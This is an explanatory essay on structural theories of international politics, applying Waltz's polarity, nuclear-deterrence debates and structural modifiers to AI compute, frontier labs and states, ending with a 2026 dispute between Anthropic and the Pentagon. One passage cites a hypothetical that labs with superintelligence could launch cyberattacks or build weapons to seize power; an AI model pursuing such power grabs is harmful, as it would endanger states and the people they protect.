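# Defining and measuring the structure of strategic power among AI-capable states and labs

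## What "structure" means in structural theories of international politics

Structural theories of international politics explain what states do mainly by how states are arranged in the international system, and only secondarily by their governments, leaders or beliefs. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave these theories their best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism, or structural realism. Waltz attributed the often similar behavior of states with very different rulers and creeds to two features of the system: no government stands above the states, and a few states are much stronger than the rest. The number of these great powers is the system's polarity. A system is unipolar with one great power, bipolar with two and multipolar with three or more.

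Writers on artificial intelligence use this vocabulary too, and they can agree on the facts about chips and models yet disagree about whether the AI world has one pole, two or many. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that as of May 2025 about three-quarters of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the banks of specialised processors used to build and run AI models, was located in the United States and 15 percent in China. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites the same shares and calls the AI world "currently bipolar". But a ratio of five to one could also be read as unipolar, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) comes close to that reading when it argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure underneath everyone's AI. Katja Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology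 investment...*, a Chatham House paper, accepts that the two countries lead today but thinks a multipolar landscape may emerge as more governments pay for AI of their own. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that the world of 2026 or 2027 would be bipolar if China could get millions of advanced chips and unipolar, at least for a while, if it could not.

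Part of this disagreement is about timing, since Bego and Amodei are forecasting while Segal is describing the present. The balance also depends on what is measured. Segal's own figures put the American lead over China at five to one in cluster performance but less than three to one in notable models (forty American, fifteen Chinese and three European in 2024), and he adds that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers. Counting companies instead of countries changes the distribution again. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity of specialised AI chips, in the last quarter of 2025. Counted by country, this is a single American share, but five competing companies own it.

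What counts as a pole depends on what counts as structure, so more data on chips would not settle the question. Waltz defined structure with unusual precision.

### Waltz's three-part definition

In Waltz's theory, a system consists of units and a structure. The units are states, the actors that matter for describing the structure. The structure is how the units are positioned relative to one another, not how they interact.

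John Ruggie's review essay *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* retraces Waltz's reason for defining structure separately from what states do. Waltz had noticed that similar outcomes keep recurring in international politics although the agents who produce them change, and he inferred that something at the level of the system was at work. Most earlier theories could not identify it, because they built the system by adding up the attributes of states and their interactions. A system defined that way is only a result, and in Waltz's phrase "not at all productive". If structure is to explain what states do, we must be able to describe it without first describing their behavior.

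Waltz therefore defines a political structure by three elements.

The ordering principle defines who has authority over whom. Inside a state the order is hierarchical, with some offices entitled to command and others required to obey. Among states it is anarchic, which in this literature means that no state is entitled to command another and no higher body can enforce agreements between them. The term does not imply disorder. Each state must in the end look after itself, which Waltz calls self-help.

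The functions of the units are the jobs each one does. A description of a domestic constitution has to list them, because courts, parliaments and ministries do different work and depend on each other for it. Under anarchy, no authority assigns tasks to states, and a state that relied on others for its defence would risk its survival, so each tries to handle its own taxation, lawmaking, policing and defence. States are "like units" in the sense that they face the same tasks, though they have very unequal means of performing them. Waltz leaves functions out of his definition of international structure because a feature that all the units share cannot distinguish one system from another. This reasoning applies only while the system is anarchic and its units are states. It does not obviously apply to a company that neither taxes nor defends a territory.

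That leaves the distribution of capabilities, or how the means of performing those common tasks are spread across the units. The structure of international politics therefore consists of anarchy and this distribution. Because anarchy has persisted throughout modern history, only the distribution varies.

### From the attribute to the distribution

An obvious objection is that Waltz tells the theorist to ignore the attributes of the units but then brings one of them, capability, back in. Capability is an attribute of the units because an army or a stock of chips belongs to a particular state.

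His answer is that capabilities are attributes of units but their distribution is not. The capability of state *i*, written *c*ᵢ, is a unit-level attribute because one can measure it by examining that state alone, counting its chips and adding up their speed. The state's share of the total, *s*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ), also depends on what every other state has, so it can change even when the state itself does not.

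Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measure) and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. A state with 1.71 million of these would hold a tenth of the total. If it bought nothing for a year while purchases elsewhere kept the total growing at the same pace, the total would reach about 56 million and the state's share would fall to 3 percent, even though it still had the same machines.

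States' attributes can also change without changing the distribution. If every state tripled its stock, each state's attributes would change, but the distribution, measured in shares, would not. The shape of the distribution would also stay the same if the United States and China swapped stocks, because Waltz's structure describes positions regardless of which states occupy them.

Waltz is right that the distribution of capabilities across states describes the system, but so does the distribution of any other attribute, such as democracy or literacy. Moving from attributes to distributions therefore cannot explain on its own why capabilities belong in the structure and forms of government do not. The explanation has to come from Waltz's premise that states are functionally alike. If all states face the same tasks and none can count on help, they are ranked by how well they can perform those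 tasks. An asset belongs in the structure because it affects that ability, and uneven distribution is not enough. This matters for AI because almost everything in the field is unevenly distributed, from patents to chatbot users.

Waltz borrowed this approach from economics. Economists describe the structure of a market by counting the firms and comparing their sizes. A market with one seller is a monopoly, one with a few large sellers is an oligopoly, and one with very many small sellers approaches perfect competition. Economists can do this without asking who runs the firms or how they are organised, and the result still supports predictions. A wheat farmer among thousands has to accept the market price, while one of three steelmakers has to consider the other two before changing its own. No farmer designed that pressure or can remove it alone. Waltz argued that one defines an international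 structure in the same way, by counting states and distinguishing them only by their capabilities.

Waltz acknowledged that the analogy is limited, because firms fend for themselves within rules that a government makes, while states do so without such rules. The analogy also shows how coarse a summary polarity is. According to Epoch AI's figures, the share of the five big American owners of compute rose from 63 to 71 percent between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. The market became more concentrated, but a count of the leading firms would have missed the change because the number stayed at five.

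### What Waltz leaves out

Capability is the only quality of states that Waltz includes in his account of structure. He leaves out whether they are democracies or dictatorships, and whether they are revolutionary or content with the status quo. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that the structure would still be anarchic even if every state became a democracy, because changes inside states do not transform it "however widespread the changes may be".

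Waltz also leaves the dealings between states out of his definition of structure, including their friendships and enmities, trade, diplomatic contacts and alliances. Alliances are the difficult case because they look like part of the structure. Waltz answered with a comparison to party systems. A party system changes if its eight parties shrink to two, but not if the eight form two camps to fight one election. Likewise, a world of several great powers in two opposed alliances remains multipolar.

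Much of the writing on AI and polarity departs from Waltz's rule that poles are individual great powers, usually without saying so. In Amodei's unipolar world, "the US and its allies" have the most powerful models. Waltz would see one pole there if the US were the only great power in the group, and more than one if some of its allies were great powers too. Bego foresees "competing, politically aligned AI blocs", which Waltz would not count as poles. Elena Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* begins with two coalitions, one that Washington and Brussels are building around infrastructure and another that Beijing is building around governance. They suggest a bipolar order at first glance, but she finds the picture far more complex. Waltz would object to counting the coalitions in the first place.

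The argument in Fortune raises a different difficulty. It rests less on how much hardware the United States owns than on the power that American export controls and data laws give Washington over hardware in other countries. That power is a concrete connection between particular states, which Waltz excludes from his definition of structure. Some other theorists would define structure by such connections.

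### Polarity, and what counts as a change

Waltz gave no threshold for how large a state must be to count as a pole. He thought this was an empirical question that common sense could answer, no harder than saying how many major firms there are in an oligopoly. That was good enough for the Cold War. His test for bipolarity was that no third power can challenge the top two. In the compute figures of May 2025, the United States has about 75 percent of cluster performance and China about 15, which leaves roughly a tenth for everybody else together, so it is hard to see a third pole. The figures don't settle whether a state with 15 percent can challenge one with 75, so on this measure the system could have one pole or two. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) describes the competition as a two-horse race, which assumes that China is close enough to the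 United States to be a serious competitor.

Phrases such as "the AI world is bipolar" also call for caution, because Waltz ranked states by all their capabilities together. He warned against weighing economic or military strength separately, since states use one to support the other. Polarity in his theory describes the international system as a whole, not a single field such as steel or AI, so a state's position in AI is at most one ingredient of its overall rank. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, draws a distinction that fits his thinking better than talk of poles does. It separates the contest for hegemony, which depends on frontier models, compute and talent, from the position of other states, which can obtain AI sufficient for their purposes without building the best models at home. Using AI in this way does not make a state a great power.

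Waltz argues that the number of great powers affects how they behave. When there are two, each watches the other and relies mostly on its own efforts. When there are more, they also depend on alliances, and Waltz observed in 2000 that uncertainty about comparative capabilities multiplies as the numbers grow. Two powers make only one pair to compare, while five make ten. Alliances add to the uncertainty because no one can be sure how well a coalition will hold together.

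Waltz also distinguished changes of the system from changes within it. Big changes in transport, communication and warfare happen at the level of the units, and he included nuclear weapons, which he considered the greatest of these changes. A change of polarity is a change in the structure, though his wording about its significance shifted. In 1979 he counted a change in the distribution of capabilities as a change of system, while in 2000 he wrote that changes of polarity had spread their effects everywhere without transforming the system. The sensible reading is that a new distribution changes the system's structure but leaves it anarchic. Transforming the system would require a different ordering principle.

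A much better model from one company is a change within the system. A Chinese advance to parity, or an American lead too large for anyone to contest, might change the number of poles and therefore the structure. Even the "commanding and long-lasting lead" that Amodei thinks possible would leave states without a common government. A common government would require something like a world body with the authority to forbid any state to build a model and the means to enforce the ban.

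### The AI terms

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. After training, the weights stay fixed while chips compute replies to users' requests. Developers must spend heavily on training before anyone can use the model. Each reply then costs little, but serving millions of users is expensive.

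Training capable AI models takes compute. Amodei uses round numbers to illustrate how ability rises with training budget. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. These costs fall as researchers find more efficient methods. An innovation that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40 percent model to $5 million, and Amodei guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Two actors with the same chips can therefore get different results. Very few companies make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

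A frontier lab is a company or institute that develops the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Segal calls these labs powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. Waltz left little room for that description, because he defined structure by the major states even though he knew about non-state actors.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run the model. The weights are a file, so anyone who copies them gets the product of a training run without paying for the run. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer can also reproduce some of a rival model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model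 on the rival model's outputs. This requires a large number of outputs but no access to the weights.

Verification capacity is an actor's ability to check what others do with AI, or to prove to others what it does itself. It depends partly on the technology's verifiability, which is the extent to which its use can be checked without giving away too many secrets. Larger activities are easier to detect. Amodei thought that a country could hide $1 billion of trade in chips but hardly $10 billion. In September 2026 Epoch AI found public trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, so outsiders could at least suspect smuggling on a scale between his two figures. A model's abilities are harder to observe than a shipment of hardware. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) even calls the opacity of AI systems "a durable structural feature", and argues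 that technologically capable middle powers can step in as mediators and certifiers where great powers cannot credibly verify one another.

"Structural" in that sentence means lasting. Waltz used the word more narrowly, for the arrangement of units, and a condition can be permanent without being part of that arrangement. His definition raises the question of whether anarchy plus a distribution of capabilities across states adequately describes a world in which a few states and a few private labs hold advanced AI. It also raises the question of where model weights and verification fit in that description. Weights start out as one lab's property but may end up on anyone's computer. Verification depends partly on the skill of each state's inspectors, but every state faces the difficulty of seeing inside a data centre.

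## Whether a technology can be structural: the nuclear case

Scholars of international politics debated whether nuclear weapons could be structural long before anyone asked the same about AI, and writers on AI now borrow that debate's vocabulary. *The Disruptive Force of Technology in International Relations* (Alexopoulos, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Piraeus, describes AI as a "structural modifier" because it changes the conditions under which states seek security while leaving them in anarchy. However, part of the thesis's evidence is that cheap autonomous systems helped Ukraine challenge a materially stronger Russia. An advantage for one army differs from a condition that every army faces, and the nuclear debate offers ways to distinguish them.

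### Waltz on nuclear weapons

In 2000 Waltz classed nuclear weapons as a unit-level change because the states that have them must still provide for their own security, but twelve years earlier he had given them a much larger role. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) set out to explain the "long peace" between the United States and the Soviet Union, beginning with bipolarity. Where there are several great powers, allies of roughly equal strength can drag each other into war. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In a bipolar world the leading states can discipline their allies, as the United States did in 1956 when it opposed Britain and France over Suez without endangering itself or the alliance. Two rivals also know whom to fear, and though they may overreact to each other,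 Waltz thought this less dangerous than the miscalculations of a multipolar world.

He did not think this was enough to explain the peace. The superpowers distrusted each other so deeply that in earlier times one of their crises might well have led to war. He attributed the rest of the peace to nuclear weapons. A government can sensibly attack a conventionally armed opponent if it will probably win, but it would have to be sure of success against a nuclear-armed one, because even the possibility of retaliation puts everything at risk.

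Retaliation requires a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a surprise attack and still hit back. Waltz argued that once both sides have such forces, the relative size of their arsenals no longer matters. He called conventional weapons relative because a country's security depends on how its forces compare with others'. He called nuclear weapons absolute because, beyond a certain level, adding more neither makes their owner safer nor increases the threat to anyone else.

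Waltz concluded that "a unit-level change has dramatically reduced a structural effect." This is consistent with his theory, since he never claimed that structure explains everything and the same article describes causes at the two levels as interacting, but it raises the question of how much structure does explain. A 2018 essay in E-International Relations calls nuclear weapons the "Achilles' heel" of neorealism because neorealists keep using them to explain why great powers no longer fight while leaving them out of the theory. In 1979 Waltz had treated nuclear deterrence as a secondary cause that reinforced bipolarity. When bipolarity ended and the great powers still did not fight, he had to rely on the weapons to explain why.

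The idea of an absolute weapon makes the problem worse. Waltz ranks states by comparing their capabilities. If such comparisons stop mattering between states with secure nuclear forces, the distribution of capabilities is less informative about the states his theory mainly concerns.

History cannot show how much of the peace among great powers was due to nuclear weapons. Bipolarity and two nuclear arsenals coexisted from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, until 1991, so their effects are hard to separate. The decades since 1991 suggest that peace among great powers does not require bipolarity, but they do not establish that nuclear weapons are the cause, because trade, democracy and the memory of the world wars may also have helped. Nuclear states have also fought on a limited scale, as India and Pakistan did at Kargil in 1999. The superpowers kept building weapons that, by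 Waltz's reasoning, they did not need. He called this a puzzle that could be solved only by looking inside the two countries.

### Conditions that belong to no single state

Part of the difficulty is that Waltz has only two categories, structural and unit-level. Anything other than anarchy or the distribution of capabilities counts as unit-level, even if it affects every state alike. Several critics looked for a category in between.

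Ruggie proposed dynamic density, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for the quantity, velocity and diversity of transactions in a society. Durkheim thought that societies change when they gain members and when their members interact more. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, Ruggie pointed out that Waltz kept the first cause, by counting great powers, but dropped the second. Ruggie's historical example is the end of the Middle Ages, when growing populations and wider markets put pressure on feudal property until exclusive territorial states replaced a patchwork of overlapping rights. Transactions among the units had helped to change the basis on which they were organised. Ruggie argued that without some such cause, Waltz can explain how a system reproduces itself but not how it turns into another.

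Ruggie also criticised how Waltz judged new technology. Waltz tended to conclude that a change had no effect on the system if it did not alter the superpowers' rank. Ruggie thought he should also have asked whether the change affected how well two superpowers could contain the dangers of anarchy. That question suits nuclear weapons well, although Ruggie did not discuss them in the essay. Dynamic density suits them less well, because the superpowers deterred each other while trading very little. Waltz observed that great powers were less involved in one another's economies than at any earlier time in modern history.

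Buzan, Jones and Little (1993), in *The Logic of Anarchy*, used a different concept, interaction capacity. It refers to the quality of transport, communication and shared organisations across the whole system, which determines how much contact, and what kind, its members can have. Dynamic density, by contrast, refers to the interaction that actually takes place. Rome and Han China were both great powers, but armies on foot and horseback could not carry a war from one to the other, so it would mean little to call their world bipolar. An intercontinental missile covers a comparable distance in about half an hour. Buzan, Jones and Little called interaction capacity systemic because it affects all the units, but not structural because it does not describe how they are arranged.

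The term "structural modifier" comes from Glenn Snyder. Joseph Nye, another American political scientist, had used "systemic process" for two influences that Waltz's scheme could not accommodate: incentives other than power, and the ability of states to communicate and cooperate. In *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory*, Snyder (1996) agreed that these were not attributes of individual states, but he wanted to keep the word "process" for the dealings between states. He called them structural modifiers and put norms, institutions and military technology, such as nuclear weapons, in the same group. A structural modifier changes the effects of anarchy and polarity without changing either one.

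Snyder also distinguished relationships from both structure and behavior. He called alignments, conflicts and interdependence "the situational context of behavior". The treaties that linked the European powers in 1914, for example, helped determine who would fight once a war began, but they were neither acts of war nor part of the distribution of capabilities. Waltz would have put them at the unit level, along with the size of the German army, whereas Snyder puts the two in separate categories.

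His treatment of nuclear weapons is less precise. He calls the technology as a whole a modifier, without distinguishing the existence of weapons that can destroy a city in seconds, which is a condition everyone faces, from the warheads themselves, which belong to particular states such as France.

### The offence-defence balance

The theory of the offence-defence balance is the most developed account of how military technology changes the effects of anarchy. It starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Even states that want only security can therefore end up in an arms race or a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of this dilemma varies even though anarchy is constant, depending on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive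 ones.

One measure Jervis considered was cost. Suppose a state must spend *r* dollars to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces, and either side can use its forces to attack. Two states that spend *x* and *y* are both secure only if *x* ≥ *ry* and *y* ≥ *rx*. Multiplying the two conditions gives *r*² ≤ 1, so both can be secure only if *r* is no greater than 1. If one state spends 60, its rival spends 40 and *r* is 0.5, the stronger state needs 20 to be secure and the weaker one needs 30, so both have enough. If *r* is 2 and the distribution of spending is the same, the stronger state needs 80 and the weaker one needs 120, so neither is secure.

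Distinguishability lets a state protect itself without alarming its neighbours, because it can buy weapons that are useful only for defence. A neighbour that buys offensive weapons then reveals its intentions. Jervis thought the world most dangerous when offence has the advantage and nobody can tell the two postures apart, and safest when defence has the advantage and the postures are distinguishable. Nuclear weapons do not defend cities, but a secure ability to retaliate deters attack at a bearable cost, which has much the same effect as a defensive advantage. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were recognisable as weapons for retaliation because they were too inaccurate to destroy a rival's missiles in their silos.

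Waltz himself used this reasoning in 1988, when he wrote, citing Jervis, that peace becomes more likely when weapons and strategies make defence and deterrence easier. Taliaferro's *Security Seeking under Anarchy* classes the offence-defence balance as a structural modifier and uses it to defend defensive realism, the view that the international system rewards expansion only under certain conditions. *Is there a meaningful offense-defense balance of technological, geographical, and human factors* (2021) argues that the balance affects the likelihood and severity of war even if, as offensive realists hold, anarchy strongly favours expansion, because it affects the prospects of deterrence.

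Scholars still disagree about how to define and measure the offence-defence balance. Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms of the theory unpersuasive, but still concludes from these disputes that it needs reformulating. Scholars also disagree about the balance's consequences. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage. As the advantage of offence grows, their welfare falls and then rises again, so a shift towards offence can sometimes leave them better off.

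Stephen Van Evera took the idea further by distinguishing the gross structure of power, which is roughly polarity, from its fine-grained structure, which includes the offence-defence balance, the advantage of striking first, the size of shifts in relative power and the ease with which a conqueror can turn captured resources into further strength. He thought these factors explain wars better than polarity does, and that states often go to war because they wrongly believe conquest to be easy. His list is useful for explaining wars, but it mixes different kinds of thing. An advantage of striking first may hold for every state, while a closing window of opportunity exists between one declining state and one rising one, and a false belief about conquest belongs to a particular government.

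### Whether nuclear weapons make anarchy untenable

All these proposals leave anarchy in place, but Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes a school of thought that does not. He sorts answers to the nuclear problem into repair, reform and revolution. Advocates of repair see the bomb as one more weapon in a long series and think states should respond with better strategy and forces. Reformers rely on deterrence, supported by diplomacy and arms control, and Deudney cites Waltz among the writers on deterrence. Revolutionists believe that nuclear weapons have changed the human relationship with nature so deeply that survival requires a different world order. Some of them want a world government, while others fear it would become despotic.

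Deudney's own concept is violence interdependence, the degree to which actors can do each other violent harm. Geography and technology determine it. In an interview (Theory Talks, *Theory Talk #60*), he argued that the restraints on power that people need for their security vary with these material circumstances. Communities that can barely reach each other can live without a common authority. If they can annihilate each other within an hour, he thinks they need mutual restraints of the kind that used to exist only within states. On this view, technology can make anarchy incompatible with security, not just soften or sharpen its effects.

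Ruggie's review quotes Waltz's answer to arguments of this type: "Necessities do not create possibilities." That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a new order to arise because the world needs one, but it does not show that the old order is safe. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show this either, because a risk of 1 percent a year would still have left about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. The record is compatible with both Waltz's confidence and Deudney's alarm.

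### Waltz's case against adding variables

Waltz's general objection to proposals like these is that each added variable makes the theory less powerful. He accepted that in reality everything is connected with everything else, but wrote in 1988 that a theory is possible only because theorists isolate one realm and identify the few factors that matter most in it. Snyder, who wanted to extend Waltz's theory, conceded that any single theory need only highlight what Waltz called "a small number of big and important things".

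The objection has force because there is so little evidence. Polarity alone gives a theorist three types of system to compare. Adding Jervis's two variables, with only two values each, raises the number to twelve. Modern history includes only a multipolar period up to 1945, a bipolar one up to 1991 and the period since. Most of the twelve categories would be empty, and a theorist could fit almost any sequence of events into them.

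Waltz left nuclear weapons out of his theory but still needed them to account for the long peace, so his full explanation had at least two causes and his theory covered only one. Snyder's solution seems better. He kept Waltz's short definition of structure and dealt with modifiers and relationships separately, so a theorist can still derive predictions from polarity alone and then state the conditions under which they should hold. Each modifier then needs its own definition and evidence, because otherwise it becomes an excuse for failed predictions.

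### Four kinds of property and how to test for them

The dispute yields four kinds of property. The first two are Waltz's: an attribute of a single unit, and the distribution of that attribute across all units. The third affects all units but is not a distribution. Ruggie, Buzan and his co-authors, Snyder and Jervis were each looking for a property of this kind, and Snyder's term for it, "structural modifier", is the most convenient. The fourth is a relation between particular units, which Snyder calls a relationship.

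The test for a unit-level attribute is whether an inspector can establish it by visiting one state. The test for a distribution is whether it keeps its shape when two states swap all their holdings, but changes shape when one gives half of its holdings to a state that had none.

The exchange test alone cannot identify a modifier, because a modifier also stays the same after the exchange. Identifying one also requires changing the condition while keeping everyone's holdings fixed. If the change alters the dangers or opportunities facing states in a given position, whichever states hold it, the condition is a structural modifier. The cost ratio *r* passes this test, since raising it from 0.5 to 2 made both states unsafe although neither state's holdings had changed.

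We can test whether a relation is between particular units by asking whether it would remain if one of the two states were replaced by another with identical holdings. The American promise to defend Japan is such a relation, because it would not automatically pass to a different country with the same economy and army.

| Kind of property | Test | Nuclear example | If two states exchange arsenals |
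|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-level attribute | Can one establish it by examining one state alone? | The number of warheads a state owns | It changes for both states |
| Distribution | Does it depend on everyone's holdings, but not on who has which? | The number of nuclear states | It stays the same |
| Structural modifier | Do the consequences change for all states in like positions when the condition changes and holdings do not? | Whether a secure second strike is feasible | It stays the same |
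| Relation between particular units | Does it disappear when another state with the same holdings replaces one of the pair? | The American nuclear guarantee to Japan | It still links the same two states, though it may be worth more or less |

The tests classify properties. They do not show how important a property is, and a unit-level attribute can matter more than a modifier.

### The tests applied to nuclear weapons

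A single warhead is a unit-level attribute. An inspector in India could count India's warheads without knowing whether Pakistan had any, and if the two countries exchanged arsenals, each warhead would change owner. In this sense, Waltz was right to put weapons at the unit level. The effect of adding a warhead, however, depends on how many the state already has, since the first makes it a nuclear state and the thousandth may change only the total.

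The number of nuclear states, which most counts put at nine, is a feature of a distribution. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would leave it at nine. The number can change without anyone building a bomb. The Soviet collapse in 1991 left one state's warheads on the territory of four (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan), and the last three had sent theirs to Russia by 1996. Moscow kept control of the launch codes throughout, so an analyst who counts states by control would say that the number never rose. The tests don't define what it means to hold a weapon, so the analyst has to settle that before applying them.

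Waltz counted great powers by their combined capabilities, so the number of nuclear states is not part of structure in his sense, even though it describes a distribution. He did not think that nuclear weapons turned weak states into great powers. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, added a nuclear state but did not change polarity.

The feasibility of a secure second strike is a structural modifier. It depends on whether a state willing to pay can hide or protect enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Suppose a state has 200 missiles in 200 silos, and each of its rival's warheads has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the rival fires one warhead at each silo, about 40 missiles survive. With two per silo about 8 survive, and with three only one or two, so the size of the rival's arsenal matters a great deal. If the same missiles were on submarines that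 nobody could find, 600 warheads would be no more use against them than 200, because the rival would have nowhere to aim them.

Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons are absolute is therefore true only under a condition that he stated himself. He wrote that states can limit their forces as long as others cannot achieve a disarming first strike. The weapons are absolute because they are easier to hide than to find, and this could change even if the bomb stayed the same. For this reason, the 2021 article on the offence-defence balance includes innovation in nuclear counterforce, the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they are used, as one of its three cases.

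Such an innovation might begin as an attribute of one state rather than as a modifier. If only one navy could track submarines, an inspector could find that ability by examining that navy, and other states would be exposed to it but still safe from the rest. Once several navies could do the same, hiding at sea would no longer protect anybody, and the general condition would have changed. Geography also affects the classification. A state without a coast has fewer places to hide missiles, so hiding them is rarely equally feasible for every state. If a modifier varied enough from one pair of states to another, it would become a set of relations.

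Deterrence between the United States and Russia is a relation between states. It requires nuclear weapons on both sides, a feasible second strike, and mutual hostility. The United States and France can also destroy each other's cities, but neither government plans its defence around that. According to the essay in E-International Relations, Waltz tried to keep the nuclear peace within his structural theory by arguing that deterrence, a relationship that rests on the distribution of nuclear weapons, keeps the peace, rather than the weapons themselves. This fails by his own definition of structure, which excludes relations between states. He could have said that any two hostile states with secure second-strike forces will deter each other. That claim is general enough for a structural theory, but it depends on the feasibility of a second strike, which his definition of structure does not include.

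## Whether AI labs count as units alongside states

That debate was about nuclear weapons, which governments built and kept, so scholars rarely had to ask whose they were. In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI models, so an analyst has to decide whether AI capabilities belong to the labs or to the states where they operate before applying the same tests.

In 1979, when people thought multinationals such as Ford, IBM and Shell might outgrow states, Waltz argued that the major states set the terms on which everyone else operates. He said they may leave companies alone for long periods but rewrite the rules when enough is at stake. In his view, non-state actors would have to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few minor states, before we needed a theory that denies states the central role.

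Charles Glaser, another realist, defended the focus on states more modestly. In a 2003 passage quoted in an E-International Relations essay, he wrote that realism is meant for relations between states, so it naturally explains less about other actors. This limits the theory's scope but leaves open whether it still covers what matters. Waltz's condition is more useful here because evidence could show that it has been met.

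### Criteria for a unit

Waltz's theory suggests four criteria for rivalling a great power, though he did not spell out what that involves. All states have to police, tax and defend a territory, so a lab that was a unit of the same kind would need some control of force, territory and law. It would have to impose rules on people who never agreed to them and keep outsiders from overriding those rules. Under anarchy nobody is entitled to command a unit, so the lab would also have to be able to defy a government with jurisdiction over its staff and data centres, and still keep both. Turning down a government contract would not be enough, because any supplier can do that.

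To count as a unit alongside states, an AI lab would need resources comparable to a great power's total resources, not just to one line in a national budget. It would also need a strategy for surviving without a state's protection, since units under anarchy must look after themselves.

The East India Company came close to counting as a unit alongside states. Around 1800 it taxed and judged millions of people in India and had an army larger than Britain's. But it held these powers under a charter that Parliament could change, and in 1858, after a rebellion in India, Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown. The company met the criteria of force, territory and law for decades, but it could not refuse the state that had chartered it. The ability to refuse therefore deserves the closest look of the four criteria.

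### The technopolar argument

The political analyst Ian Bremmer made the best-known case for counting technology companies. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) added "technopolar" to the terms unipolar, bipolar and multipolar because he saw big technology companies becoming geopolitical actors in their own right. He thought a handful of them had amassed enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he later recalled the three futures he had sketched at the time. Technology companies prevailed in two of them, and in the third a technological cold war let states reassert control over a fragmented cyberspace.

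*The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) revises the argument. It opens with Ukraine, where Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied thousands of terminals for its satellite internet service, Starlink, after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and Musk refused. In an extract published by The Living Library, Bremmer argues that such firms exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space and, increasingly, over the physical world. However, his subtitle, "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power", describes fusion rather than rivalry. If a company's power has merged with its government's, an analyst who lists them as two units counts the same power twice.

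The Starlink case only partly meets the refusal criterion, because Ukraine is not a great power and had no jurisdiction over SpaceX. The same limit applies to Segal's warning that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

Segal's evidence on resources is stronger. Washington invested about $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He also cites OpenAI researchers who found it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. These figures show who pays for AI, but not that any lab has the means of a great power. The $109 billion came from many investors and went to many companies, and the American military budget is several times as large. The exceptions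 to "nearly every country" could also be the United States and China, the two states that matter most for Waltz's condition.

Segal adds that labs that achieved superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans in every field, could launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power. A lab that could do this against a great power's resistance would meet Waltz's condition, so it could count as a unit because of what it could do to states, not because of its current spending.

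### The Pentagon and Anthropic

States have powers over labs that labs do not have over states. A state can license businesses, control exports of chips and models, and arrest executives. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American president can require companies to prioritise orders for national defence.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested some of these powers in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".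 Anthropic dropped all but two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Agencies began to comply the same day.

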